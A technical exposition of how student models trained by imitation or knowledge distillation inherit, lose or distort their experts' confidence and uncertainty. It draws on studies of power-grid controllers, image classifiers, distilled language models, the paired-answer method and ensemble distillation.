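Real tasks contain many situations like the van, where a student can't predict what the expert will do but its mistakes do little harm. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained neural networks to copy two rule-based experts on a simulated power grid of 14 substations. Both experts act when the load on a line reaches 97% of its limit. The greedy expert simulates every permitted switching action and takes the one that gives the lowest peak load. The N-1 expert looks for the action that would leave the grid safest if another line failed.

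The students learned from 196,477 of these decisions. On new ones, they predicted the expert's exact action only 76.4% of the time, despite extensive tuning.

One reason was that a few actions made up most of the data, and the students predicted rare actions even less often than the experts took them. Log loss can produce this without any fault in the training. If 70 of 100 similar-looking states led to a common action and 30 to a rare one, the best student gives the two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it always takes its most probable action, it will never take the rare one in these states. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because accuracy was only 61.1% on the fifth most frequent action.

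The other reason was overlap: the experts took different actions in states that looked nearly the same to the student. The researchers found the most similar other state for each of 2,500 states. The students' accuracy was 93.0% where the expert had taken the same action in both states, and 44.4% where it had taken different actions.

The students nevertheless ran the grid almost as well as the experts.

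| Controller | Days completed, all lines working | Days completed, unplanned outages |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| Greedy expert | 99.7% | 81.8% |
| N-1 expert | 100% | 92.4% (greedy during outages) |
| Student | 96.3% | 86.3% |

Many of the disagreements must have been harmless in the sense that the grid got through the day, although an action can be worse than the expert's without causing a blackout. Some disagreements were serious, and De Jong and colleagues noticed that a single bad action sometimes made the student fail a whole day. When they simulated each action first and did nothing if it would make an overload worse, the student completed 98.9% of days with all lines working.

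The study didn't report the students' confidence. From the derivation, we expect it was low in the overlapping states, where the expert's actions were hard to predict. An engineer who took low confidence as a sign of danger would often be wrong.

Not all of this doubt is like the van example, though. De Jong and colleagues suspect that much of the overlap came from hidden information, because the experts used forecasts of supply and demand that the students didn't have. Two states can look the same to the student but need different actions if demand is about to rise in only one of them. The expert is not indifferent in such a case, and the student's doubt may be a good reason for caution.

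### Calibrated for which event?

The clearest measurements of what a student's confidence tracks come from language models. In an appendix on calibration, Busbridge and colleagues examined 198-million-parameter students trained by experts of several sizes. Some students learned from the expert's full distribution over next tokens, and others only from its top choice. The researchers measured both types' calibration for two events.

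| Event | Student of the full distribution | Student of the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| The real text continues with this token | Calibrated | Overconfident |
| This token is the expert's top choice | Underconfident | Calibrated |

Suppose the expert gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and real writers choose them at the same rates. A student trained to match the full distribution has a confidence of 0.6 in its top token, and the real text continues with that token 60% of the time. But the token is always the expert's top choice, so 0.6 is far too low as a probability that the student's top token matches the expert's. A student trained only on the expert's top choice has a confidence near 1, which is right for predicting that choice but about 40 percentage points too high for predicting the real text.

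The researchers then trained students on 128 billion tokens instead of about 4 billion. Each type of student became better calibrated for the event it had trained on and worse calibrated for the other. Students trained on the top choice are therefore overconfident about real text because they learn to predict a different event, not because they lack data.

They also compared the student's confidence with the expert's. Students trained on the expert's full distribution matched their experts well where the students were confident. Where the students were less confident, large experts were often more confident than the students. The students had the most trouble copying their experts where the experts were most confident. So some of the students' uncertainty came from their own errors in copying rather than from the experts' uncertainty.

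### Why this needs a calibrated expert

The students trained on the full distribution were calibrated for real text because their experts were. Across seven expert sizes, the calibration error was only 0.4% to 0.6%. The experts had been trained to predict web text, and therefore to match the frequencies of real tokens.

Suppose that in every situation $s$, the expert's probability for an action equals the chance that the action is right. The best student averages the expert's probabilities over the situations it can't tell apart. That average equals the average chance that the action is right in those situations, so the student's confidence is calibrated for being right too.

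Even if the expert is calibrated on average, the student can still be miscalibrated. Suppose the expert gives the same answer in three equally common kinds of case, with a confidence of 0.7 in A and B and 0.5 in C. The answer is right 90% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B and C. The expert is calibrated, because its answer is right 70% of the time across A and B together. If the student can't tell B from C, it matches the expert most closely with a confidence of 0.6 in both, but the answer is right only 50% of the time. In A, its confidence is still 0.7, although the answer is right 90% of the time. The expert's errors in A and B cancelled out because it had the same confidence in both, but the student's confidence differs between them.

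A model can be calibrated for real text without being calibrated for the truth. If 80% of writers complete a sentence with a popular myth, an expert that gives the myth a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text. A student that copies the expert will be just as well calibrated on text, but it will be 80% confident in a false claim.

### What an overconfident expert passes on

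Image classifiers are often much worse calibrated than the language models in that study. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) distilled 17 expert classifiers into two kinds of student on CIFAR-100. The experts' calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy for one kind of student and 90% for the other ($R^2$), compared with 68% and 56% for the experts' own accuracy. The experts also differed in other ways, such as their architecture, so these correlations don't prove that calibration was the cause.

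A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the expert's confidence. It softened the expert's probabilities by dividing its scores by an extra 1.5, which changes its confidence but not its answers. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* reports accuracies and calibration errors, from which each network's mean confidence can be calculated.

| Expert and student | Expert's accuracy | Expert's mean confidence | Student's mean confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's overconfidence gap |
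|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different architectures, usual expert | 79.4% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 16.9 points |
| Different architectures, softened expert | 79.4% | 78.8% | 81.9% | 73.7% | 8.2 points |
| Similar architectures, usual expert | 75.6% | 86.8% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 11.1 points |
| Similar architectures, softened expert | 75.6% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 2.2 points |

In each row, the student's mean confidence is within about three points of its expert's. When the expert's confidence fell by nine or ten points, the student's fell by eight or nine, while the student's accuracy rose by less than one point. So the expert's confidence largely determined the student's, as the derivation predicts.

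The rows with different architectures also show that a weaker student can be more overconfident than its expert. In the first row, the student was about as confident as the expert but nearly seven points less accurate. An ideal student would have been less confident wherever it couldn't predict the expert. This one apparently learned the expert's confidence on its training photographs and applied it to new ones, where it made more mistakes.

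A better-calibrated expert doesn't always produce a better-calibrated student. On a measure that also includes the probabilities of the categories the network didn't choose, softening made the first expert worse (0.081 to 0.131) but its student better (0.130 to 0.101). The paper's explanation is that the students were also learning from true labels, which always give one category a probability of 1, and a slightly underconfident expert can offset this.

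### Earlier results and the temperature behind them

Older studies had already linked the expert's calibration to the student's performance. In *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, Yang and Song (2021) softened the predictions of four image classifiers with temperatures between 1.29 and 1.47, which reduced their calibration error from 0.031–0.035 to 0.014–0.021. They then used three of the classifiers as experts in nine expert-student pairs. Calibrating the expert raised the student's accuracy in eight pairs, by at most about 0.4 points. Yang and Song didn't report whether the students' confidence improved.

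Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) measured the calibration of an expert and a student with the same architecture in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*. When they applied the temperature to both networks during training, the student's calibration error was almost identical to the expert's. When they applied it only to the expert, the student was generally much better calibrated than the expert, although too high a temperature could make the student's calibration worse again.

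This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between studies. Using the same temperature for the expert and the student leaves a student that closely matches the expert with the expert's original confidence, while softening only the expert changes the student's confidence. For example, an expert with scores of 4, 1 and 0 is 94% confident in its first option. If it is right in only 80% of such cases, a student that matches the unsoftened expert will be overconfident by 14 points. Softening only the expert at a temperature of 1.5 makes the student 83% confident, which is nearly right. At a temperature of 4, the student is only 54% confident, which is 26 points too low.

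| Study | Temperature during training | True labels too? | Student's calibration for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busbridge and colleagues | 1 for both | No | Good, like the expert's |
| Zhang and Sabuncu | Same for both | Yes | Almost identical to the expert's |
| Zhang and Sabuncu | Expert only | Yes | Mostly better than the expert's, but worse if the temperature is too high |
| *The Role of Teacher Calibration* | 4 for both, plus 1.5 for the expert | Yes | Much better than with 4 alone |
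| Mishra and colleagues | 50 for both | Yes | Worse than the expert's in five of six pairs |

Temperature alone can't explain the last row, because a perfect student would have matched the expert's calibration there too. But these students had different architectures from their experts and were less accurate. The researchers had also divided the expert's part of the loss by the number of categories, which improved calibration but lowered accuracy somewhat.

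*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) states that the usual KL loss transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, which fits the results above. It adds that a student can rank the options as its expert does and still be poorly calibrated. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 rank three options in the same order as 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Only a student that matches the expert's probabilities inherits its calibration, whether good or bad.

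The gap between language models and image classifiers may also come partly from the data. Busbridge and colleagues trained expert and student on different parts of a very large collection of text, whereas image experts and students often learn from the same limited set of photographs. An expert can be far more confident about a photograph it has trained on many times than about a new one, and the student then copies that extra confidence.

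The student learns more from the expert's probabilities than softening alone can explain. Zhang and Sabuncu compared distillation with label smoothing, which makes every true label less certain by the same amount. They set both methods to give the correct category a probability of about 0.85 on average. Distillation generally led to a much smaller calibration error, so the student evidently benefited from the expert being surer about some photographs than others.

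In another experiment, researchers trained a student, used it as the expert for the next student, and continued for ten generations without true labels. The networks generally became more accurate and less certain with each generation. No new information about the photographs entered the process, so the drop in certainty came from repeated copying. The drop may have been an improvement if the first expert was overconfident.

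### What true labels change

So far, the derivation has assumed that the student learns only from the expert. If the loss gives weight $\lambda$ to true labels and $1-\lambda$ to the expert, both at a temperature of 1, the best student's probability is

$$\lambda \Pr(a \text{ is right} \mid o) + (1-\lambda)\Pr(\text{expert does } a \mid o)$$

Correctness now affects the confidence directly, in proportion to $\lambda$. The confidence is therefore a blend of two forecasts, and it is calibrated for neither event unless the two forecasts agree.

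In practice, true labels can also make a student overconfident. A large network can learn to give nearly every training label a probability close to 1, then remain almost as confident on new photographs that it misclassifies. To counter this, Mishra and colleagues blended pairs of photographs or pasted part of one into another, and trained the student on the true labels of both. They gave the expert only the original photographs. With plain distillation, the students' calibration errors ranged from 0.091 to 0.135 across six pairs of networks. With blended photographs, they ranged from 0.042 to 0.051, and every student was better calibrated than its expert. On photographs with the artificial frost, training on blended photographs reduced the student's calibration error from 0.188 to 0.049.

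A student can therefore become better calibrated than its expert, but it needs evidence from another source, and how much it needs depends on the case. For the driver that always brakes for plastic bags, the 2025 image study's weight of 0.1 on true labels would lower the best student's confidence in braking only from 1 to 0.9. The weight would have to exceed one half before the student gave driving on a higher probability than braking. Someone other than the expert would also have to supply the correct label for plastic bags.

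## Can the expert's own ignorance be passed on to the student?

A student's uncertainty can reflect the expert's ignorance only if the expert's output is different when the expert is guessing. The training target must also preserve that difference.

### How each condition fails

The first condition fails with an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, such as the Atari experts of Rusu and colleagues. Suppose such an agent has practised at one junction thousands of times, and its values there are 1.00 for pulling out and 0.98 for waiting. At a second junction, unlike anything in its training, its network happens to output 1.00 and 0.50. The agent pulls out at both. Soft targets make this worse. At a temperature of 0.01, they give pulling out a probability of 0.88 at the familiar junction and almost 1 at the unfamiliar one, so the student learns to be more confident where the expert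 was guessing. The gap between two action values estimates how much the choice matters, but the agent has no output that indicates how reliable that estimate is.

The second condition fails when engineers ask the expert, a language model, each question only once. The expert might give one year a probability of 0.97 for a famous battle, but spread its probability over four years (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) for an obscure one. Its distribution varies with its ignorance, but the recordings contain only one year for each battle, so a student that fits them closely will be nearly certain of both answers.

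If the student can't tell many obscure questions apart, it learns how often the expert gives each answer across them, so its prediction stays spread out and keeps some of the variation in the expert's answers. That variation disappears when the student can recognise each question, which a large network often can after several passes over the same recordings.

### Spread within one student and between students

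*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) distinguishes the spread of a single student's predictions from the spread between students distilled separately. Ideally, the first would match the expert's spread and the second would be zero.

A student trained on one sampled answer can become certain where the expert was uncertain. If an expert gives two answers a probability of one half each, and many students each learn one sampled answer perfectly, half of them become certain of the first answer and half of the second. Each student's prediction has an entropy of zero, but the average of their predictions still has an entropy of one bit. The expert's uncertainty has become disagreement between students, which can't be detected by using only one of them.

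Cui and Pei prove a general version. If the average of the students' distributions has no more entropy than the expert's distribution, then individual students on average also have no more entropy than the expert, because averaging distributions never lowers entropy. They checked the assumption using the variety of sampled answers as a stand-in for entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

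Their clearest result concerns linear regression. The expert's answer to input $x_i$ is $x_i^\top \theta_E + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The student fits a line to these answers by least squares. With $X$ for the table of all training inputs, the variance between students at a new input $x$ is

$$\sigma^2\, x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$$

The variance between students is therefore proportional to the variance of the expert's noise. Each student outputs a single number, so it has no spread of its own.

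In the simplest case, every input is the same and the student predicts the average of $n$ answers, which has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If the expert's answers have a standard deviation of 10, students trained on 100 answers differ by about 1, and students trained on 10,000 differ by about 0.1. Students disagree less as the number of answers grows, even though the expert's noise stays the same. The noise also doesn't represent ignorance in this setting, because the researchers added it themselves, at the same level for every input.

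A test of the result on Boston house prices used 1,000 students at each noise level. The variance between linear students grew roughly in proportion to the noise, as predicted, but the variance between small neural networks grew faster.

### What several answers per question add

Cui and Pei distilled the language model GPT-2 into ten students based on the smaller DistilGPT2, using biomedical questions. With one sampled answer per question, the students' own answers covered a narrower range than the expert's. The spread between students hardly changed when the researchers raised the expert's temperature but rose when they slightly altered the students' starting weights, so students can disagree for reasons unrelated to the expert.

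The researchers also tested whether a student's spread followed the expert's from question to question. They drew ten answers per question from each model and measured how much they differed in meaning. In the table, an $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the expert's spread predicts the student's perfectly.

| What the student trained on | $R^2$ with the expert's spread | Similarity to the correct answer | Variance between students |
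|---|---|---|---|
| One expert answer per question | 0.071 | 0.319 | 0.015 |
| Three expert answers | 0.109 | 0.346 | 0.016 |
| Five expert answers | 0.138 | 0.353 | 0.017 |
| Five, weighted by variance | 0.152 | 0.365 | 0.017 |
| Correct answers only, no expert | 0.151 | – | – |

Training on more answers per question helped the student track how much the expert's answers varied. But the last row shows that a student never trained on the expert's answers tracked this as well as the best distilled student did. Some questions probably allow more varied answers than others, and any model trained on this material can learn which. The additional answers undid the harm from single-answer training, but the experiment doesn't show that the expert's ignorance was passed on to the student.

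The variance between students also did not fall, although Cui and Pei present greater stability as one of the benefits. The measure is rough because it captures only how much the students differ in their similarity to the correct answer. Two students with very different answers can count as identical if both are equally far from it.

In the regression experiments, the researchers averaged the expert's $k$ answers before training, which divides the variance of the noise by $k$. This makes the target more accurate but removes the expert's spread. If the expert answers 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the student is trained on a target of about 5. To preserve the spread, the student has to train on the answers separately.

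The weighted version mixes the expert's average answer with the student's own, giving more weight to whichever varies less. If the expert's answers have a variance of 4 and the student's a variance of 1, the expert gets a weight of 0.2. In theory, this gives the target with the lowest possible variance. But a student that always makes the same mistake also has a low variance, so it would mostly keep that mistake.

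Cui and Pei also trained simple classifiers on only an expert's top choices, and concluded that the students largely preserved its uncertainty. Their figures for the harder datasets suggest otherwise. When the task was to predict a forest's type from map data, a logistic regression expert had an average entropy of 0.80 and its student only 0.41, with almost the same accuracy (71.8% and 71.7%). Cui and Pei call the difference insignificant because the two ranges of one standard deviation overlap. But those ranges show how much entropy varies across the 10,000 test examples, not how precisely the averages are known. The standard error of the difference is below 0.01, so training on top choices alone removed about half of the uncertainty. The rest can't have been copied from the expert, since the targets contained no uncertainty. It probably reflects the student's difficulty predicting the expert's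 choice near the boundary between two categories.

### Why one answer can't separate randomness from ignorance

Even a student that matches the expert's distribution exactly learns only the total uncertainty. To see what would separate its two parts, suppose a student has to predict coin tosses and knows only which bag each coin came from. Bag A contains fair coins. Bag B contains trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. Bag C contains bent coins, half that land heads 90% of the time and half that land heads 10% of the time.

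If the training data contain one toss of each coin, heads come up half the time for every bag, so the best prediction is 0.5 for all three, and no amount of such data would distinguish the bags. Two tosses of each coin would, because the first toss reveals how a trick coin will land next but doesn't help predict a fair one. For bag C, two heads come up in $(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 41\%$ of pairs, so the probability of heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$.

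Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method:

1. For each situation, they collect two independent answers from the source the student has to imitate, such as two people who label the same image.
2. The student learns to predict the first answer, and then the second with the first in view.
3. In use, the student predicts an answer $y$, then predicts again as if $y$ had been the first answer it saw.
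4. The rise in the probability of $y$ measures what the student did not know.

The title compares the second prediction to cheating in an exam, which only helps someone who doesn't already know the answer. With $p(y)$ for the first prediction and $p(y \mid y)$ for the second, the measure is

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big]$$

To see why this isolates ignorance, let $\pi$ be the true probability of $y$ for a particular coin, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over the coins the student can't tell apart. Two tosses of one coin are independent, so a student that predicts pairs correctly gives $y$ twice in a row a probability of $\mathbb{E}[\pi^2]$. Its first prediction is $\mathbb{E}[\pi]$. So $V = \mathbb{E}[\pi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\pi]^2$, which is the variance of the true probability around the student's prediction.

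| Bag | First prediction | Second prediction after heads | Ignorance $V$ | Randomness | $V$ if one toss is recorded twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B, trick | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C, bent | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The total variance is 0.25 for every bag, but the pairs let us divide it correctly. For bag C, the square root of 0.16 is 0.4, which is the distance from the prediction of 0.5 to each of the true values, 0.9 and 0.1.

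The last column applies when someone has only one toss of each coin and enters it twice. The second answer then always equals the first, whatever the coin, and the measure returns the total variance. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove both results for numerical outputs such as a steering angle. The variance of a calibrated student's prediction is

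$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $X$ is the situation, and the outer average and variance run over all situations the student treats as the same. With two independent answers, the covariance that the student predicts between them equals the second term alone. With one answer used twice, it equals the sum. Foglia and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to report its ignorance from single answers unless someone makes assumptions about how the data arose.

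### The pairs method in practice

Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The student predicted what share of people would choose each label, so the researchers could compare its estimated squared error with the actual one. They also made a harder version by adding categories and scrambling the pixels in the middle of each photograph. The results below compare the method with an ensemble of eight networks, whose disagreement served as the error estimate.

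| Photographs | Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Ordinary | Pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Harder | Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Harder | Pairs | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement among its members stayed the same. The pairs method closely tracked the increase in error, and on the ordinary photographs it was as accurate as the ensemble. These figures come from the better of two network designs. The other design underestimated its error by 13% to 24%.

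In free text, a statement may have a low probability only because it can be phrased in many ways. The method therefore uses the ratio $C = p(y)/p(y \mid y)$, which largely cancels the effect of phrasing. If the student is calibrated on pairs, the chance that the source would never give the answer $y$ is on average at most $1 - C$. For the trick coins, $C$ is 0.5, and half of them can never land heads. The bound can be loose. It is 0.39 for the bent coins, even though all of them can land heads.

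Researchers tested the ratio on a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of pi. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, it gave "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5%, which rose to 4.8% once it had seen that statement as a first answer, for a ratio of 0.53. The ratio was 0.25 for "Sure, that's six", which makes a more specific claim. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally a little below the bound. But the model was not perfectly calibrated, and a few malformed sentences got ratios of 10,000 or more, although the maximum should be 1. The researchers suggest rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

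In the third test, experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe taught a student to cross a frozen lake. The student could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would lead it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. With a limit of 0.05 on the distance between $C$ and 1, it crossed when it could see the patch and walked around the lake when it could not. Both demonstrations in a training pair had the unsafe patch in the same place, and without this match the method would have failed.

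Pairs also allow a check on a finished student that answers yes-or-no questions. If the student predicts $\hat{p}$ and the true probability is $\pi$, two independent answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1 - \hat{p})(Y_2 - \hat{p})\big] = (\pi - \hat{p})^2$$

The randomness in the two answers cancels because they are independent. Johnson and colleagues use such products, from pairs set aside for this, to correct the student's estimates of its own error. The guarantee on the corrected estimates requires no assumptions about the source, but it holds only on average, for new situations drawn from the same distribution as the pairs.

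### Whose ignorance the pairs reveal

The pairs method measures the student's uncertainty about its source, not the source's ignorance about the world. When asked twice about a plastic bag, the simulator-trained driver brakes both times. The student already predicts this, so seeing the first answer doesn't change its prediction of the second, and $V$ is close to zero even though neither has learned that the bag is harmless.

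For the expert's ignorance to reach the student, engineers would have to apply the method one level higher. The expert would learn from pairs of independent real answers, and the student would copy the expert's predictions for pairs. The same algebra as before then gives

$$V_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{expert}}] + \text{Var}(p_{\text{expert}})$$

where the average and the variance run over situations the student can't tell apart. Suppose the expert has $V = 0.04$ in two equally common kinds of situation, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for an action. A student that confuses the two kinds gives the action a probability of 0.7 and has $V = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$. Its reported ignorance is the expert's plus what it lost in copying. This assumes that the student matches the expert's pair predictions as well as its input allows. The experiments of Johnson and colleagues do not include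 this second step, and many tasks offer only one real answer per situation. A driver can't overtake the same lorry twice under identical conditions.

### Experts made of many networks

An ensemble can meet the first condition without paired answers. Separately trained networks tend to agree on questions that the training data settle, and may differ on those the data leave open. Several methods try to pass this pattern on to a single student. Vadera, Jalain and Marlin (2020), in *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, describe two earlier methods and add their own.

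| Method | What it needs from the expert | What the student outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian dark knowledge (Balan and colleagues, 2015) | A stream of networks that all fit the data | Their average prediction |
| Generalised version (Vadera and colleagues) | The same | The average prediction and the networks' average entropy |
| Ensemble distribution distillation (Malinin and colleagues, 2019) | Each network's separate prediction | A distribution over predictions |

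In Bayesian dark knowledge, engineers add random noise to the expert's training updates so that its weights keep moving among settings that fit the data. At regular intervals, the student trains briefly on the expert's current predictions and gradually learns their average over time. Engineers therefore don't have to store every version of the expert or run them all to make a prediction.

But the average reflects only the total uncertainty. It is 0.5 when two networks both give an action a probability of 0.5, and also when one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The method meets the second condition only in part, because the target includes the effect of the networks' ignorance but doesn't show how much of the total uncertainty comes from it.

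In the generalised version, Vadera and colleagues train a second student to output the average entropy of the networks' predictions. Subtracting this from the entropy of the first student's prediction gives the ignorance. The total entropy is 1 bit in both cases. In the first case, the average entropy is also 1 bit, so the ignorance is zero. In the second, the average is 0.47 bits, so the ignorance is 0.53 bits.

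The students did not always learn these quantities well. Students with the same architecture as the expert had an average entropy error of 0.016 on handwritten digits but 0.245 on small colour photographs, where the maximum possible entropy is 2.3. An error of this size could hide the ignorance, which is often a small difference between two larger numbers. In another experiment, the researchers covered part of each digit with a square. The student's predictions fell furthest behind the expert's when the squares were medium-sized. With small squares the expert was nearly always confident, and with very large ones it gave all digits about the same probability, and both patterns are easy to copy. For one medium-sized square, the best student needed 6.6 times as many parameters as one of the expert's networks. Passing on uncertainty may therefore reduce the savings that motivated the distillation.

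Ensemble distribution distillation instead trains the student to predict how the networks' answers are spread. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to probability distributions. For two actions, a Dirichlet with parameters 50 and 50 describes networks that all give probabilities near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Parameters of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average but describe networks that mostly give probabilities near 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.35. However, the answers of real ensembles may not fit a Dirichlet distribution. When Vadera and colleagues adapted the method to their stream of networks, the adapted version had an entropy error of 0.328 on colour photographs, compared with 0.146 for their own method with a student of the same size.

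They also tested how well students recognise unfamiliar inputs, and report that their method beat the adapted one on several tasks that depend on uncertainty. Recognising such inputs depends heavily on the distillation data, because the student learns how much the networks disagree only on the examples engineers give it. These examples need no true labels. Balan and colleagues widened the range by adding random noise to the training inputs, and engineers could also include photographs or road scenes from outside the original task.

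No choice of data helps when all the networks are wrong in the same way. Ten drivers trained in the same faulty simulator would all brake for the plastic bag, and their agreement would look like knowledge. Johnson and colleagues show a milder version of this in a yes-or-no problem with one number as input. When the input is near zero, the correct probability changes too rapidly for the networks to fit. Even with a lot of data, the networks in the ensemble all learned much the same wrong curve and reported little uncertainty about it.

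### Correcting the expert's doubt with true labels

*Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes calibrated uncertainty distillation, which works with a single expert and needs access to the expert's weights and to true labels for the training examples. The researchers first fine-tune the expert with a bonus for entropy on examples it gets wrong or is unsure about. Then they correct the remaining errors in the targets by moving probability from a wrong top answer to the right one. If the expert gives a wrong answer 0.8 and the right one 0.1, their settings move 0.4, so the student trains on 0.4 for the wrong answer and 0.5 for the right one.

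The method was designed for classifying short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank. On wrong answers to these questions, the student's calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for students of three other distillation methods. Because all of these answers are wrong, the calibration error equals the student's mean confidence. A student could lower it by being less confident in every answer, so the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is better evidence. It was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for ordinary distillation.

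Kim and colleagues also gave questions from unrelated datasets to students trained on the bank's questions. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of question apart was 0.945 with one dataset and 0.968 with another, only slightly better than the best rival's 0.939 and 0.958. The improvement was clearer when the threshold let through 95% of the bank's questions. The share of unrelated questions that also passed then fell from 30% to 24% with the first dataset and to 20% with the second.

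These students were uncertain in more appropriate places, but much of that uncertainty came from the labels. The method finds the expert's errors by comparing the expert's answers with the correct ones, so it can correct a blind spot only if the labelled examples include it. It also helps less when there are few possible answers. On news articles with four categories, the student's mean confidence in its wrong answers was still 0.80, no better than one rival's.

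### When a control policy's spread looks like doubt

Many agents that control a robot's joints output a mean torque and a standard deviation for each joint, then draw the torque from that bell curve. A student can copy both numbers, for instance when the expert reads exact positions from a simulator and the student has only camera images. The copied standard deviation measures how much the expert varies its torque, which is not necessarily how unsure the expert is.

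Its main purpose in training, however, is exploration, because an agent that never varies its actions can't discover better ones. Many training methods even pay a bonus for variety. Suppose a random deviation with standard deviation $\sigma$ costs the agent $c\sigma^2$ in reward on average, and the bonus is $\beta \log \sigma$. The agent does best where the slope $-2c\sigma + \beta/\sigma$ is zero, so

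$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{2c}$$

With $\beta = 0.02$, the standard deviation is 0.1 when the arm inserts a peg and precision matters ($c = 1$), and 1 when the arm swings through the air ($c = 0.01$). The agent may know both movements equally well. The spread of its actions depends on how much a deviation lowers the reward and on the size of the bonus the engineers chose.

Some of the spread may still reflect inexperience, because an agent that starts with a wide spread and narrows it with practice may keep a wide one for movements it has rarely tried. But the size of the spread alone doesn't show which explanation applies. Some agents also use one standard deviation per joint for all situations, which fails the first condition.

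### When a language model copies a stronger model's doubts

Both conditions can hold when a weaker language model learns to repeat the doubts that a stronger one states in words. The expert outputs "95% sure" when it knows the answer and "30% sure" when it is guessing, and the recordings keep the difference. The student may still be badly calibrated, as in this example with 100 questions.

| Questions | Expert correct | Student correct | Confidence the student states |
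|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that both can answer | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 30 that only the expert can answer | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| 20 that neither can answer | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The expert is perfectly calibrated, and the student copies its stated confidence exactly. But the student's mean confidence is 82% and only 62.5% of its answers are correct, so it is overconfident by 19.5 points. This gap comes entirely from the 30 questions that only the expert can answer.

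The student's stated confidence accurately reflects how likely the expert's answer is to be right, but the student attaches it to its own answer, so it can be too low as well as too high. For example, a student that has also trained on a hospital's internal guidelines might answer a question about them correctly while repeating the expert's "30% sure". The student's confidence has to be based on its own record of right and wrong answers, which requires someone to check those answers against the truth.

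## What happens to confidence when the expert knew things the student cannot see?

An expert with hidden information may be sure of a choice when the student cannot be. The student copies the choice without seeing that information, so its confidence can end up too low, too high or on the wrong action. Which of these happens depends on the loss, whether the student remembers its own past actions, and whether there is an action the expert often takes regardless of the hidden information.

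### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in front of four doors. The first opens only with a long code and has a reward of 1 behind it. One of the other three, chosen at random each round, hides a reward of 2, and the remaining two each hide a penalty of 2. The expert knows where the reward of 2 is and goes straight to that door. The student doesn't know, so its best policy is to learn the code by trial and error and collect 1 every time.

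A student that copies the expert gives each of the three unlocked doors a probability of one third, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −0.67. It gives the door with the code a probability near zero, because the expert never uses it. All four probabilities are correct forecasts of what the expert will do. The equal probabilities show that the student can't tell the unlocked doors apart, but the near-zero probability looks like strong evidence against the door with the code, which is the only safe choice.

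Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the student's best copy of it the imitation gap. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a track, with the goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks there directly, while the student sees only the adjacent squares. Until an end comes into view, the best copy of the expert steps left or right with equal probability. If the ends are 10 squares away, the student takes an average of 81 steps to see an end and another 10 to reach the goal. A student that picked a direction and kept to it until an end came into view would average 19 steps instead of 91.

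An expert that knows less can be better to copy. In a two-dimensional version of this task, the researchers varied how far the expert could see. Students did almost as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further.

A well-informed expert also never demonstrates how to find out what it already knows. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a classic problem with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. Opening the gold door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. Listening at the doors gives −1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it never listens. Its copy opens a door at random and gets −45 on average, while an agent that listened first would get 9. The copy gives listening a probability near zero,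 which again accurately predicts the expert's behavior.

### Taking its own actions as evidence

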